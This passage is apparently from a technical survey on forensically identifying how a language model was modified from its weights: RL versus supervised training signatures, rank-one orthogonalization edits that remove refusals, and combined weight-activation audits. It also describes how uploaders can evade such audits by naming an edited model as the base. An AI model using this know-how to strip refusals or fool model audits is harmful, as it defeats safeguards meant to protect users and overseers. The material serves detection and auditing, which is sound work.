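The exact figures depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues used the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 that Zhu and colleagues later criticized. They also give results for a much stricter one, and Zhu and colleagues applied their own test mostly to newer models:

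| Measurement | Reinforcement learning and DPO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, tolerance 0.00001 | 68.5–96.0% | 6–15% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, tolerance 0.00000001 | 50.4–87.6% | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, same stored bits | 36.3–91.7% | 0.6–18.8% |

The correction is large for some models. Under the stricter tolerance, the share of unchanged weights falls from 96% to 72% for Eurus-7b-kto and from 81% to 52% for a Mistral model trained with PPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. The middle row also includes mistral-orpo-alpha, which is missing from the main results and had only 53% unchanged weights even under the loose tolerance.

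The two kinds of training still don't overlap in the bottom row, but it contains only three supervised models and twelve trained by reinforcement learning. The most useful comparison in it is between two models that one project, UniReason, trained from the same 14-billion-weight base. Supervised training left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while GRPO left 68.3% unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the differences they examined had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank, and contrast this with LoRA. That figure is weak evidence when applied to released files, because Altaf's noise comparison shows that random noise alone can give a rank this high.

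### Data, learning rate and rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues' own controls show that the training algorithm isn't what decides the share. They compared training on answers that the model was already likely to give with training on unfamiliar ones:

| Training | Data close to the model's own output? | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the model's own correct answers | Yes | 91.2% |
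| Supervised, on its own correct answers, in repeated rounds | Yes | 69.4% |
| DPO, after supervised training on similar data (Tülu 3) | Yes | 81.4% |
| Supervised, on other data (Tülu 3) | No | 6.8% |
| DPO, on unfamiliar data (Zephyr) | No | 7.7% |

Supervised training can thus leave as many weights unchanged as reinforcement learning, and DPO can leave as few as supervised training. The researchers conclude that familiar data is a main reason weights stay unchanged, because a model that already gives an answer a high probability needs little change to learn it. Two safeguards that keep a model close to its starting point made almost no difference. For example, 69.8% of the weights stayed unchanged in a GRPO run with a penalty for drifting from the original model, compared with 68.8% in a run without it.

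However, these models come from several projects, so their settings differ as well as their data. Zephyr's DPO stage moved the weights by 0.7% of their norm, the most of any of the 12 later training stages that Qi and colleagues measured. A larger move changes more stored weights, regardless of what data was used.

The learning rate may affect how many weights change more than the data does. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), about 99% of a model's weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning. Most of the resulting updates are too small to change a bf16 value. Developers keep the learning rate low because higher rates make reinforcement learning unstable. In that paper's GRPO experiments, training became unstable at rates above about 0.000005.

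*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that, with a learning rate of 0.000001, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the bf16 weights of Qwen3-1.7B changed at each step. The 32-bit master copy keeps the parts of updates that are lost in rounding to bf16, so a weight that drifts steadily in one direction reaches a new bf16 value every 50 to 200 steps. Weights that move back and forth may never do so. The share of weights left unchanged therefore also depends on the length of the run. In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, this share fell during training and levelled off at around 80%.

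When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in their reinforcement-learning runs, most of the weights that had stayed unchanged at the lower rate changed too. They also cite a study in which storing the weights in 32-bit format had a similar effect. So a model trained with reinforcement learning can differ from its base in nearly every weight if its maker used a higher learning rate or released a 32-bit file.

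The opposite mistake is just as easy. Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO, keeping the weights in bf16 without a master copy. Rounding froze these shares of the weights, with nearly the same result for both methods:

| Learning rate | Frozen weights |
|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 99% |
| 0.000005 | 90–91% |
| 0.00005 | 36–46% |

These shares cover almost the whole range that Zhu and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. An examiner who finds 90% of the weights unchanged can't tell from that figure alone whether the maker used reinforcement learning or ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a common memory-saving setting. The cut-off by weight size described earlier can help tell them apart.

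Zhu and colleagues argue that the structure of the pretrained model steers updates toward particular weights, and that rounding only makes this pattern visible. Five reinforcement-learning runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, two runs both changed 55% to 60% of the weights that either had changed, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. When the researchers rotated or reordered a layer's matrices before training, the overlap in that layer fell to the chance level.

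Their chance level assumes that all weights are equally likely to change, but small weights have finer bf16 steps and so change more easily in every run. Rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small. Rounding alone would therefore tend to produce both results. The pattern may be real, but an examiner couldn't use it to recognize reinforcement learning in a model of unknown history.

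### Whether the direction of the change identifies the algorithm

The direction of the weight change might be more informative than its size or the number of changed weights, since those depend so much on settings. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same mathematics problems with several methods. Most were "offline" methods, which learn from a fixed set of answers, here written by a stronger model. The table shows the cosine between each method's weight difference and that of plain supervised fine-tuning.

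| Method | How it differs from supervised fine-tuning | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | Uses only the correct answers | 0.98 |
| RIFT | Weights each answer by its reward | 0.97 |
| Offline GRPO | Weights each answer by its reward relative to its group | 0.74 |
| DFT | Multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives it | 0.57 |
| DPO | Contrasts correct with incorrect answers | 0.06 |
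| Online GRPO | Has the model generate new answers during training | 0.025 |

RFT and RIFT are practically indistinguishable from supervised training, and all three performed about equally well on a mathematics test. Online GRPO and DPO moved the weights in almost entirely different directions. The gap between the two versions of GRPO suggests that generating fresh answers matters more than the GRPO formula.

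DPO's separate direction is harder to interpret because Nikolich and colleagues trained the DPO model with a learning rate ten times lower and on about 1,800 answer pairs, compared with some 75,000 examples for the other offline methods. The learning rate alone can change an update's direction, since raising it tenfold for the same method gave a cosine of only about 0.55 between the two updates.

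Two supervised runs that differed only in their random seed were less alike than a supervised run and an offline GRPO run that shared a seed. Their cosine was between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate. Nikolich and colleagues trace this to LoRA, which they used for all the runs, because it starts from a random matrix A. The strongest output direction agreed almost perfectly between seeds (0.99), while the strongest input direction hardly agreed (0.07). Full fine-tuning has no random starting matrix, so its direction may be more reproducible.

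Even then, an examiner would need to compare the direction with those of reference models trained from the same base on similar data, and the examiner doesn't have the maker's data. There is also no common reinforcement-learning direction to search for. The weight differences from online GRPO and DAPO, a close variant, had a cosine similarity of −0.16.

Results from released models are similar. Qi and colleagues compared pairs of models that different groups had trained from the same base model. Apart from one exception, the cosine similarities were between 0.003 and 0.146, and pairs trained with the same kind of method were no more alike than pairs trained with different kinds.

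The exception is the UniReason pair, for which Qi and colleagues found a cosine of 0.98 between the weight changes in the supervised and GRPO versions. This is more likely the result of subtracting the wrong base than evidence, as they take it to be, that the algorithm has almost no effect on direction when the data and computation are matched. Qi and colleagues subtracted Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, but Zhu and colleagues give the parent as Qwen3-14B-Base, which was only pretrained. Zhu and colleagues also found that 68.3% of the GRPO version's weights were identical to that model's, which would be very unlikely if it were the wrong parent.

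If so, both of Qi and colleagues' differences contain the same large gap between the two Qwen models, plus a smaller change from UniReason's training. The sizes fit this explanation. The difference was 8.25% of the weights' norm for GRPO and 8.4% for supervised training. If the shared gap accounts for 8.25% and the supervised change is perpendicular to it, the expected cosine between the two differences is 8.25/8.4, or 0.98. A web-research agent in the same study seems to have the reverse mismatch, and its difference is also about 8%. The other four models that went straight from a pretrained base to reinforcement learning moved by only 0.1% to 0.5%.

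### When supervised training hides the later stages

Many makers use supervised training first and then DPO, reinforcement learning or both. Qi and colleagues measured how far each stage moved the weights, as a share of their norm:

| Model | Supervised stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | 29.0% | 0.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 18.9% | 0.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | 3.8% | 0.7% |
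| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-DPO | 0.6% | 0.03% |

The later changes were also nearly perpendicular to the supervised ones. For OLMo-3, adding a perpendicular change of 0.2% to one of 24.8% raises the total only to 24.801%. An examiner who subtracts the pretrained base from the final release will therefore see almost only the supervised stage. For MiMo, the weight difference had a stable rank of 382 both before and after the reinforcement-learning stage, although that stage's own change had a stable rank of 69.

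An analyst can measure the later stage only if the maker has also published the model from between the two stages. The later stage can change behaviour a lot even when it barely changes the weights. Klear-Reasoner's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 60.4% to 71.7% in a stage that moved the weights by 0.2%.

The size of the update also explains much of the difference in how far the singular vectors rotate. A larger update can rotate a leading group of singular vectors further, so a training stage that moves the weights a hundred times less will usually rotate them less too. Zhu and colleagues found the difference in rotation even when supervised training and reinforcement learning had reached similar mathematics scores, but training runs with similar scores can still move the weights by different amounts.

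Shiromani's "leverage" tries to correct for the size of the weight change. It measures how much more the model's next-word predictions shift under the actual change than under a random one of the same size. Among released models from three families, it was about 5 for supervised stages, 388 to 1,508 for reinforcement learning and 378 to 22,570 for DPO. An examiner can compute it with only the weights from before and after the change and some ordinary text.

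But leverage generally falls as supervised training or DPO moves the weights further, and supervised stages move them furthest. In controlled runs that had all moved the weights by 0.1%, DPO's leverage was only two to four times that of supervised training. Changing other parts of the DPO recipe, such as the loss formula and batch size, changed leverage by a factor of about five to six in another model, and training without a master copy lowered it by a factor of up to seven. So leverage, too, mostly separates heavy training from light.

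### How precisely an examiner can name the training

An examiner with the direct parent and a bf16 release can usually tell roughly which kind of training the maker used. If the weights have moved by more than 1% of their norm and fewer than a fifth of them are unchanged, it was probably supervised training or continued pretraining. No correctly matched reinforcement-learning or DPO stage in these studies moved the weights that far. Separating supervised training from continued pretraining is harder because the two can move the weights by similar amounts. In Shiromani's measurements, stretches of pretraining shorter than 30,000 steps moved the weights less than longer ones, which moved them by 10% to 92%, a range that includes several of the supervised stages above.

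If the weights have moved by less than 0.5% and most of them are unchanged, the maker trained the model lightly. That fits reinforcement learning and DPO, but also supervised training on the model's own answers, a low learning rate or training without a master copy. This evidence isn't enough to name a specific algorithm such as PPO, GRPO or DPO. Somewhat larger changes are also ambiguous, because the ranges for supervised training and DPO overlap. The lightest supervised stage in Qi and colleagues' collection moved the weights by 0.6%, slightly less than Zephyr's DPO stage.

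These boundaries come from models whose training was already known. None of the studies tested whether an examiner could identify the training method of an unlabelled model, so the error rate is unknown. If only the pretrained base and the final release are available, an examiner can say whether the maker retrained the model heavily or lightly, but can't rule out a later stage of reinforcement learning.

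## Recognizing orthogonalization

Orthogonalization is easier to check than training because it computes the new weights from the old ones with a formula that has only two unknowns, a direction and a strength. The examiner can recover both from ΔW, whereas a weight difference left by training depends on data and settings that the examiner never sees.

### What the edit does to a matrix

Orthogonalization stops a matrix W from writing to the residual stream along a direction r, a vector of length one. With a strength factor λ added, the edit from the first section becomes

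W′ = W − λr(rᵀW)

The row vector rᵀW shows how much each input coordinate adds to the output along r. Multiplying the column r by this row gives a matrix that produces only that part of the output, and the maker subtracts λ times this matrix from W. Setting λ to 1 removes the output along r completely, and setting it to 0.5 removes half. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) calls this factor α.

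The weight difference is

ΔW = −λr(rᵀW)

This is a column times a row, so it has rank one. Its left vector is r, its right vector is Wᵀr scaled to length one, and its singular value is λ‖Wᵀr‖, with a minus sign on one of the two vectors. Here is the edit applied to the three-by-three matrix from the first section, with r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and λ = 1:

```
  base W           derivative W′              ΔW
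 2  1  0       1.28  −0.80  −0.48     −0.72  −1.80  −0.48
 0  3  1      −0.96   0.60   0.36     −0.96  −2.40  −0.64
 1  0  2       1.00   0.00   2.00      0.00   0.00   0.00
```

An examiner can read r off the columns of ΔW, which are all multiples of (0.6, 0.8, 0). Multiplying the base matrix by r gives rᵀW = (1.2, 3.0, 0.8), and every row of ΔW is a multiple of this vector. The examiner can therefore use the columns of ΔW and the base weights to predict the direction of its rows.

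If the maker uses one direction r throughout the model, r is the left vector in every edited matrix, while the right vectors and sizes vary with the base weights. In the embedding matrix, however, r is the right vector, because that matrix stores one row per token and writes those rows to the stream. The same is true of any matrix that the maker edits to stop it reading along r.

The edit is usually large enough to survive rounding. Averaged over all directions, ‖Wᵀr‖ is the norm of W divided by the square root of the stream's width. In Google's Gemma 4 12B, with a stream width of 3,840, a full-strength edit should change a matrix by about 1.6% of its norm. Rounding to bf16 adds an error of about 0.15% of the norm, which would account for roughly 1% of the difference's squared norm.

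### Why a rank-one LoRA would not match

A rank-one LoRA also changes a matrix by a column times a row, γbaᵀ. But each matrix has its own trained b and a, and nothing in training pushes b to be the same in every layer or a to be proportional to Wᵀb. The cosine between a and Wᵀb should therefore be close to zero, as it is for most unrelated high-dimensional vectors.

A LoRA trained specifically to reduce a matrix's output along r would imitate orthogonalization most closely. Its column would be close to r, but its row would start out proportional to (rᵀW)C, where C is the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs x. That matches rᵀW only if the inputs vary equally in all directions, which the inputs to a language model's layers don't. Training until the output along r vanished for every possible input would produce the orthogonalization exactly, but ordinary training on text doesn't have this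 goal.

This resolves an ambiguity from the discussion of LoRA, where an adapter of rank 16 could look like a rank-one change because one direction dominated. The examiner can test that direction against the base weights:

1. List the changed tensors. Standard orthogonalization changes only matrices that write to the residual stream.
2. Decompose each ΔW and check that only one singular value, σ₁, lies above the noise floor.
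3. Multiply the base matrix by the left vector u to get Wᵀu, and take its cosine with the right vector v. For orthogonalization it should be very close to −1.
4. Estimate the strength as λ = σ₁/‖Wᵀu‖.
5. Compare u across matrices, ignoring its sign.

The third step is the most useful because it applies to each matrix separately, so it still works if the maker used a different direction or strength in each layer. In that case, the fifth step would find no common direction. The sign of the cosine also matters, because +1 would mean that the maker had strengthened the output along u.

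A full-strength edit (λ = 1) should be detectable even without the base model. It makes rᵀW′ zero apart from rounding, so none of the edited matrices writes along r, and placing them side by side gives a matrix with one singular value close to zero. An unedited model might also write little along some direction, so the examiner would need to compare the result with other models. This check would miss a partial edit or one that uses a different direction in each layer.

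### How published variants compare

Most published measurements cover only the rank of the difference and the list of changed tensors. Abliterlitics is an open-source toolkit for comparing models edited to remove refusals. Its *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares ten such variants and two LoRA adapters with Google's original. The last two columns show averages over the changed tensors.

| Variant | Tensors changed, of 666 | Directions holding 90% of the energy | Share of energy in the strongest |
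|---|---|---|---|
| huihui | 12 | 1.0 | about 100% |
| llmfan46 | 16 | 1.0 | 96.6% |
| prithiv | 56 | 1.0 | about 100% |
| abliterix | 58 | 1.0 | 98.7% |
| TrevorJS | 66 | 1.0 | about 100% |
| apostate | 60 | 10.5 | 79.3% |
| coder3101 | 86 | 8.7 | 57.6% |
| jwest33 | 329 | 5.4 | 94.4% |
| openyourmind | 620 | 10.6 | 60.1% |

Five of the ten are rank one by every measure in the toolkit. They changed their matrices by 1.1% to 3.5% on average, in line with the 1.6% the algebra predicts. The two merged LoRAs, both rank two, changed theirs by less than 0.1%. Rounding distorted these changes so much that the two leading directions held only 63% of the energy in one LoRA and 77% in the other.

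The tenth variant, obliteratus, is missing from the table because its measurements conflict. In the toolkit's output, the strongest direction has 18.9% of the energy but a rank-one approximation captures 94.5%, though both figures should describe roughly the same quantity. The figures for openyourmind also conflict, at 60.1% and 27.6%, so its row is only a rough guide.

The test has to rely on agreement between a model's own ΔW and its base weights, because an examiner can't look for one known refusal direction in all these models. The weight differences of the ten variants are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of at most 0.06 between prithiv's and any other. For two full-strength edits of the same matrix, the cosine between the weight differences should be roughly the square of the cosine between the removed directions. A value of 0.06 therefore suggests directions with a cosine of about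 0.25, and most pairs were probably further apart.

### Edits that preserve row lengths

Removing a direction slightly changes the length of each row of a matrix. Some makers scale the rows back to their original lengths, hoping to do less damage to the model. The result is W′ = S(W − rrᵀW), where S is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors, and the difference becomes

ΔW = −rrᵀW + (S − I)(W − rrᵀW)

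The second term can have full rank, so the edit is no longer strictly rank one, but in practice the difference is tiny. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with unrelated rows, removing a typical direction changes a row's length by about 0.03%. The second term is then about a fiftieth as large as the first and holds less than 0.1% of the energy, well below the rounding error.

Consistent with this, Abliterlitics found a clean rank-one change in the 66 edited tensors of TrevorJS's variant, even though that variant preserves row lengths. The departure from rank one would be larger if r had a few dominant coordinates. A row whose coordinate in r is 0.5 would lose about 13% of its length, and restoring that length would add a visible second direction to ΔW.

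### Edits along several directions

A maker can also remove several directions from the same matrix. If the k columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors, the edit is W′ = W − λR(RᵀW), and the difference W′ − W has rank at most k. A LoRA of rank k can produce a difference of the same rank, so rank alone doesn't distinguish the two.

The base weights W can still be used to distinguish a multi-direction edit from a trained LoRA. Let the columns of U be the left singular vectors of ΔW whose singular values are above the noise floor. After a multi-direction edit, every row of ΔW should be a linear combination of the rows of UᵀW, even if the maker gave each direction a different strength, because the edit only recombines the base matrix's existing outputs along those directions. Training a LoRA does not impose this constraint on the rows of ΔW.

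In *Qwen3 VL 4b Heretic*, DreamFast compares four model variants, three with single-direction edits and one with a blend of such edits. DreamFast publishes models and Abliterlitics reports on Hugging Face, and made the variants with Heretic, a tool that automatically searches for an edit that removes refusals. In the first three variants, each from a single search trial, every edited matrix had a rank-one difference, with 96.6% to 99.7% of the energy in one direction. The fourth, which averages several trials, needed an average of 2.7 directions in the attention output matrices and 4.2 in the MLP down matrices, and the strongest direction's share of the energy fell as low as 53.9%.

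Some of the averaged edits had an effective rank of 20, which is more than a handful of rank-one edits can produce. Rounding noise probably accounts for part of that rank, because the average of edits that point in different directions is smaller than the individual edits. All four variants complied with all 400 harmful requests in a standard test, so their behaviour didn't show that one had been made differently.

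The tool's name isn't enough to determine the edit's rank either. Among the Gemma variants, llmfan46 and coder3101 both come from the Heretic family, but only llmfan46's edit is rank one.

### What the changed tensors add

DreamFast, in *Gemma 4 E4B*, sorts 23 variants of a smaller Gemma model by which tensors their makers changed:

| Changed tensors | Variants |
|---|---|
| Attention output matrices only | 3 |
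| Attention output and MLP down matrices | 10 |
| The same, plus query and key matrices | 1 |
| MLP matrices and some per-layer gates | 1 |
| The same 294 tensors of seven types | 4 |
| 345 or 381 tensors of twelve types | 4 |

The first 13 variants fit standard orthogonalization because their makers changed only matrices that write to the residual stream. The makers of the next two also changed matrices that read from it. For the matrices that read, the examiner should swap the roles of the left and right vectors, because an edit that stops a matrix from reading along r has r on the right and Wr on the left.

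DreamFast classes the group with 294 changed tensors as full fine-tunes. Those tensors are seven types in each of 42 layers, so the changes could also have come from a LoRA attached to those seven types. Telling the two methods apart requires a rank test.

Fine-tuning can also hide an earlier edit. One of the four, deckard, is a Heretic edit that someone then fine-tuned, and it complied with 95.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 30.8% for the original Gemma. The fine-tuning changed so many tensors that the ones changed by the edit no longer stand out. If the fine-tuning was light, the leading direction of ΔW in the attention output matrices should still pass the third step of the test, even though the full difference no longer has rank one.

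Two variants in the last group, sdft and obliteratus, have the same 381 changed tensors, but the average change was 7.5 times larger in obliteratus. Obliteratus complied with 72.0% of the requests, while sdft complied with 30.8%, the same as the original. An examiner who looked only at the list of changed tensors would have treated the two variants as alike.

The trace of orthogonalization doesn't show what the removed direction represented. In another variant, the maker used the same kind of edit on the attention output and MLP down matrices to reduce neutral hedging instead of refusals. That variant's compliance rate was 33.5%, barely above the original's.

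Comparing the variants with each other also revealed copies. One pair was identical bit for bit, and another had a cosine of 0.99999. The two identical models complied with 99.3% and 98.5% of the requests, so a difference of that size can arise by chance.

### An audit that combines weights and activations

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tests a simpler version of the rank check on a larger collection, together with a measurement of how the model behaves internally. The first signal is the rank-one energy fraction:

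E₁ = σ₁² / Σσᵢ²

E₁ is the share of a weight difference's energy in its strongest direction, averaged over the attention output and MLP down matrices in the middle third of the layers. A clean rank-one edit scores 1, and an edit with k equally strong directions scores 1/k. E₁ is the reciprocal of the stable rank, so the supervised fine-tunes in the previous section, with stable ranks of 11 to 382, would score roughly 0.09 or less. The formula gives 0/0 for an unchanged matrix, so an examiner should average only over the changed ones.

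The second signal, the activation gap, requires running the model, so it relies on more than the weights alone. The examiner feeds harmful and harmless prompts to both the suspect model and a trusted reference model. In each model, the examiner measures how far apart the activations for the two kinds of prompt are along the reference's refusal direction. The gap, written ρ, is the suspect's separation divided by the reference's. It is near 1 if the refusal mechanism is intact and falls towards 0 if the maker has removed it.

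Hurtado standardizes both signals, so that each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one in a reference population, and adds them:

s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

A high score means a concentrated weight change together with a weakened refusal signal.

The test set came from a registry of 273 public models, which covered the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and versions of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek. A single workstation could process 71 of them. Hurtado excluded 14 that still refused harmful requests, which left 57 edited models, and added 37 benign ones: 26 instruction fine-tunes, nine merges and two official instruction-tuned models.

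To test whether the audit transfers, Hurtado set the threshold using all but one model family, applied it to the excluded family, and repeated this for each family. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen edited model scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on edited models and the accuracy on benign models.

| Signal | AUROC, all families | Edited models caught, held-out family | Benign models flagged, held-out family | Balanced accuracy, held-out family |
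|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |
| Rank-one energy fraction | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Activation gap | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |

With a threshold chosen on the whole set, the combined score detected 53 of the 57 edited models and flagged five of the 37 benign ones. The paper's summary gives the four misses as the held-out result, but the held-out detection rate of 90% means about six models were missed.

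The improvement over weights alone is modest in AUROC (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.09). It matters more on an unfamiliar model family, where the weight threshold missed more than a quarter of the edited models. An examiner with only the weights should expect the lower figures in the second row.

Hurtado also tried a measure that comes close to estimating λ. It compares what the suspect's and the reference's matrices write along the refusal direction and related directions, and takes the largest loss. Its balanced accuracy on held-out families was 0.82, about the same as E₁'s. This measure uses directions obtained from the reference model, while the test above takes the direction from ΔW and checks whether the base weights predict the rest.

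### What each signal misses

The activation gap uses a single direction, measured at the last token of the prompt, so it can miss an edit along several directions and works less well on models that reason before answering. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated several chains of thought for each prompt and several answers for each chain. In all four models they studied, fixing the chain of thought made the outcome much more predictable, so at least some decisions to refuse form during the reasoning. The models always refused some other prompts, whatever the chain of thought. An edit leaves the same kind of weight difference wherever the decision to refuse forms, so E₁ can catch some cases that the gap misses.

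E₁ isn't guaranteed by its formula to recover multi-direction edits, although Hurtado says it does so in general. An edit with three equally strong directions in one matrix would score only 0.33, while one that uses a different single direction in each layer would still score 1. Many Heretic models were probably edited in the second way, since most of those in the Abliterlitics reports have rank-one edits.

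Weights can reveal an orthogonalization even when it leaves refusals intact. In a controlled edit, Hurtado removed a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction. The weight signal, E₁, was 1.0, which correctly indicated an orthogonalization. The activation gap stayed at 0.99, which correctly indicated that refusals were intact, and the model produced no unsafe answers. Removing the refusal direction itself brought the gap to about 0 and made 75% of the answers unsafe.

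The audit's labels also reflect behavior, since a separate language model assigned them by judging whether each suspect complied with harmful requests. The 57 positives could therefore include models fine-tuned to comply as well as orthogonalized ones. The 0.95 measures how well the audit finds models that don't refuse, and its accuracy at recognizing orthogonalization could be higher or lower.

### Confusion with benign edits

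Any concentrated change raises E₁. At a cut-off of 0.5, the weight signal alone flagged 90% of the edited models but also 22% of the benign ones. A LoRA with one dominant direction or a merge of similar adapters could exceed this cut-off.

Adding the activation gap reduced the false alarms to five: three of the 26 fine-tunes (12%) and two of the nine merges (22%). Hurtado concludes that merges are the main problem, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

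Full fine-tuning may also be less distinct from orthogonalization than the stable ranks suggest. Hurtado fully fine-tuned Qwen models in six ways, with supervised training or DPO, and reports that E₁ stayed high even as the models stopped refusing. This conflicts with the previous section, where full fine-tunes produced widely spread differences. Short runs on little data can produce concentrated changes, which might explain the discrepancy. A high E₁ alone isn't enough to show that a model was orthogonalized.

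Edits that strengthen refusals cause the same confusion. Hurtado tested a model that had received both a refusal-removing edit and training meant to make refusals more robust. It refused every harmful request, compared with 12% for a version without that training, yet its E₁ was 1.0. The removal edit alone may have produced the rank-one change, so this is weak evidence about models whose makers only strengthened refusals. However, a rank-one edit that amplifies the refusal direction would also score 1. The benign set contained no models with strengthened refusals, so the reported false-alarm rate may be too low for them.

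Hurtado tried to fix this by counting the weight change only when it was aligned with the refusal direction. This didn't help because strengthening and weakening refusals can both act along that direction. For a direct edit, the sign in the third step would distinguish the two, but a trained change has no such fixed relation to the base weights.

### A false reference model

Both signals depend on the reference model, though an honest mistake in choosing it can be harmless. When Hurtado compared an edited Qwen3 model with the pretrained base instead of the instruction-tuned version, E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for the audit to detect the edit.

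That tolerance may not extend to other models. The previous section put the gap between Qwen3-14B and its pretrained base at about 8% of the weights' norm, several times the size of a typical orthogonalization. If a gap that large were spread over many directions, an edit of 1.6% of the norm would account for only about 4% of the gap's energy.

A dishonest uploader can defeat the audit without any training by naming an already edited model as the base. Hurtado tested two models this way, and both escaped detection, with activation gaps of 0.69 and 0.73. In the extreme case, the uploader names the suspect itself as the base, which makes ΔW zero and the gap exactly 1. Hurtado recommends accepting a base only if its original publisher has signed it, and suggests auditing the declared base as well, but doesn't test this.

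Even with a genuine reference, an owner who knows how the audit works can train a model that passes it but still complies with harmful requests.

### Looking only at activations

An examiner can also test for missing refusals without using the weight difference. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) runs a model on pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts and measures how well its activations separate the two kinds. The separation is measured in within-group standard deviations, and a model passes if it scores above 3.5. This first test needs no reference model.

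An edited Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.33, compared with 5.67 for the original, and received a warning. An edited Gemma-2-9b passed with 4.54, almost the same as the original's 4.66. Yet in a behavioural test it complied with all 20 harmful requests, while the original complied with only one. The edit had rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts but left the separation itself largely intact.

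The second test compares the suspect model with a trusted base. The suspect passes if the cosine between their separating directions is at least 0.8 and the separation changes by less than 20%. Messenger counts the edited Gemma as caught, but the comparison reveals the edit only in the layers where the cosine fell below 0.8, to a minimum of 0.70. The average cosine across layers was 0.83 to 0.84, above the cut-off. At the layer where the original model separated the prompts best, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by 15%, so the edited model would have passed there too.

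On held-out families in Hurtado's collection, the first test caught only 35% of the edited models and the second only 42%. In Messenger's set of 14 models, the first test also gave its most serious warning to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official release that complied with 95% of harmful requests. Messenger treats this as a success because the model was indeed permissive, but it would be a false alarm for an examiner trying to determine whether someone had altered the model.

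The Gemma case also shows a limit of the rank-one weight test. According to the uploader, standard orthogonalization worked poorly because Gemma 2 normalizes the output of each attention and MLP step before adding it to the residual stream. The uploader used a different kind of intervention and rescaled the embedding matrix. Comparing the new embeddings with the original Gemma's should show the rescaling as a nearly constant ratio, but the rank-one test alone would not identify it as part of an edit to remove refusals.

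## Recognizing a merge and recovering its ingredients

A merge leaves no distinctive pattern in the weight difference. Averaging two fully fine-tuned models gives a dense, full-rank ΔW, as a single full fine-tune does. Averaging a rank-16 LoRA with a rank-32 one gives a difference of rank 48, as two stacked adapters would. To recognize a merge, an examiner has to compare the model with its parents (the models that were merged) as well as with the base, and show that its weights are a combination of theirs.

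Most methods for reconstructing family trees can't represent a merge, which has more than one parent. Ogawa and colleagues, for example, assume that every model except the root has exactly one parent and that no model is missing. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, many merges are made with a few popular software libraries that typically document the parents. An examiner therefore needs to recover the recipe mainly when the maker has removed that record or used other software.

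### What each merge method does to the weights

In the formulas below, W is a matrix of the shared base model, W₁ and W₂ are the matching matrices of two parents, and τ₁ = W₁ − W and τ₂ = W₂ − W are their task vectors.

| Method | Merged matrix |
|---|---|
| Linear averaging | w₁W₁ + w₂W₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1 |
| Task arithmetic | W + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ |
| Slerp | [sin((1 − t)Ω) · W₁ + sin(tΩ) · W₂] / sin Ω |
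| TIES | W + λ · (average of the task-vector entries that survive trimming and a vote on the sign) |
| DARE | W + λ₁D(τ₁) + λ₂D(τ₂), where D deletes random entries and enlarges the rest |

Averaging is a special case of task arithmetic. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026) shows that a weighted average of models equals the base plus the sum of their task vectors, with the same weights. Conversely, task arithmetic with two task vectors, scaled by λ₁ and λ₂, is a weighted average in which the base has weight 1 − λ₁ − λ₂.

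Slerp (spherical linear interpolation) moves from one parent to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. Ω is the angle between the parents, and t sets how far along the arc the merge lies. When the parents are similar, Ω is small and the arc is almost straight. For parents with a cosine of 0.99, a halfway slerp multiplies each by 0.5013, while averaging multiplies each by 0.5.

TIES is meant to stop task vectors from cancelling each other out. It discards the small entries of each task vector, chooses a sign for each weight by majority, and averages only the entries with that sign. If three task vectors change a weight by 0.004, 0.002 and −0.003, TIES drops the negative entry and changes the weight by 0.003. Plain averaging would change it by 0.001.

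DARE keeps each entry of a task vector with probability p, called the density, and divides the entries it keeps by p. At a density of 0.6, an entry τ becomes 1.67τ 60% of the time and zero otherwise. Its average is still τ, but its standard deviation is 0.82τ, so the noise is nearly as large as the task vector.

Bin Adil and Aamir treat all five methods as close to linear, arguing that TIES and DARE are linear on average. This is true of DARE, whose deletions are random, but not of TIES in general, because its trimming and voting depend on the entries themselves, as the example shows. A linear fit to a TIES merge could therefore give somewhat wrong proportions.

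*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit et al., 2026) found that only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model when varied existing models were merged. Task arithmetic is also the easiest merging method to analyse, so makers who choose a method by its results may tend to use the one that is easiest to analyse.

### Fitting weights that sum to one

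Write each model's weights as one long list, with y for the suspected merge and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the candidates. The examiner looks for the proportions α that minimize

‖y − (α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …)‖²

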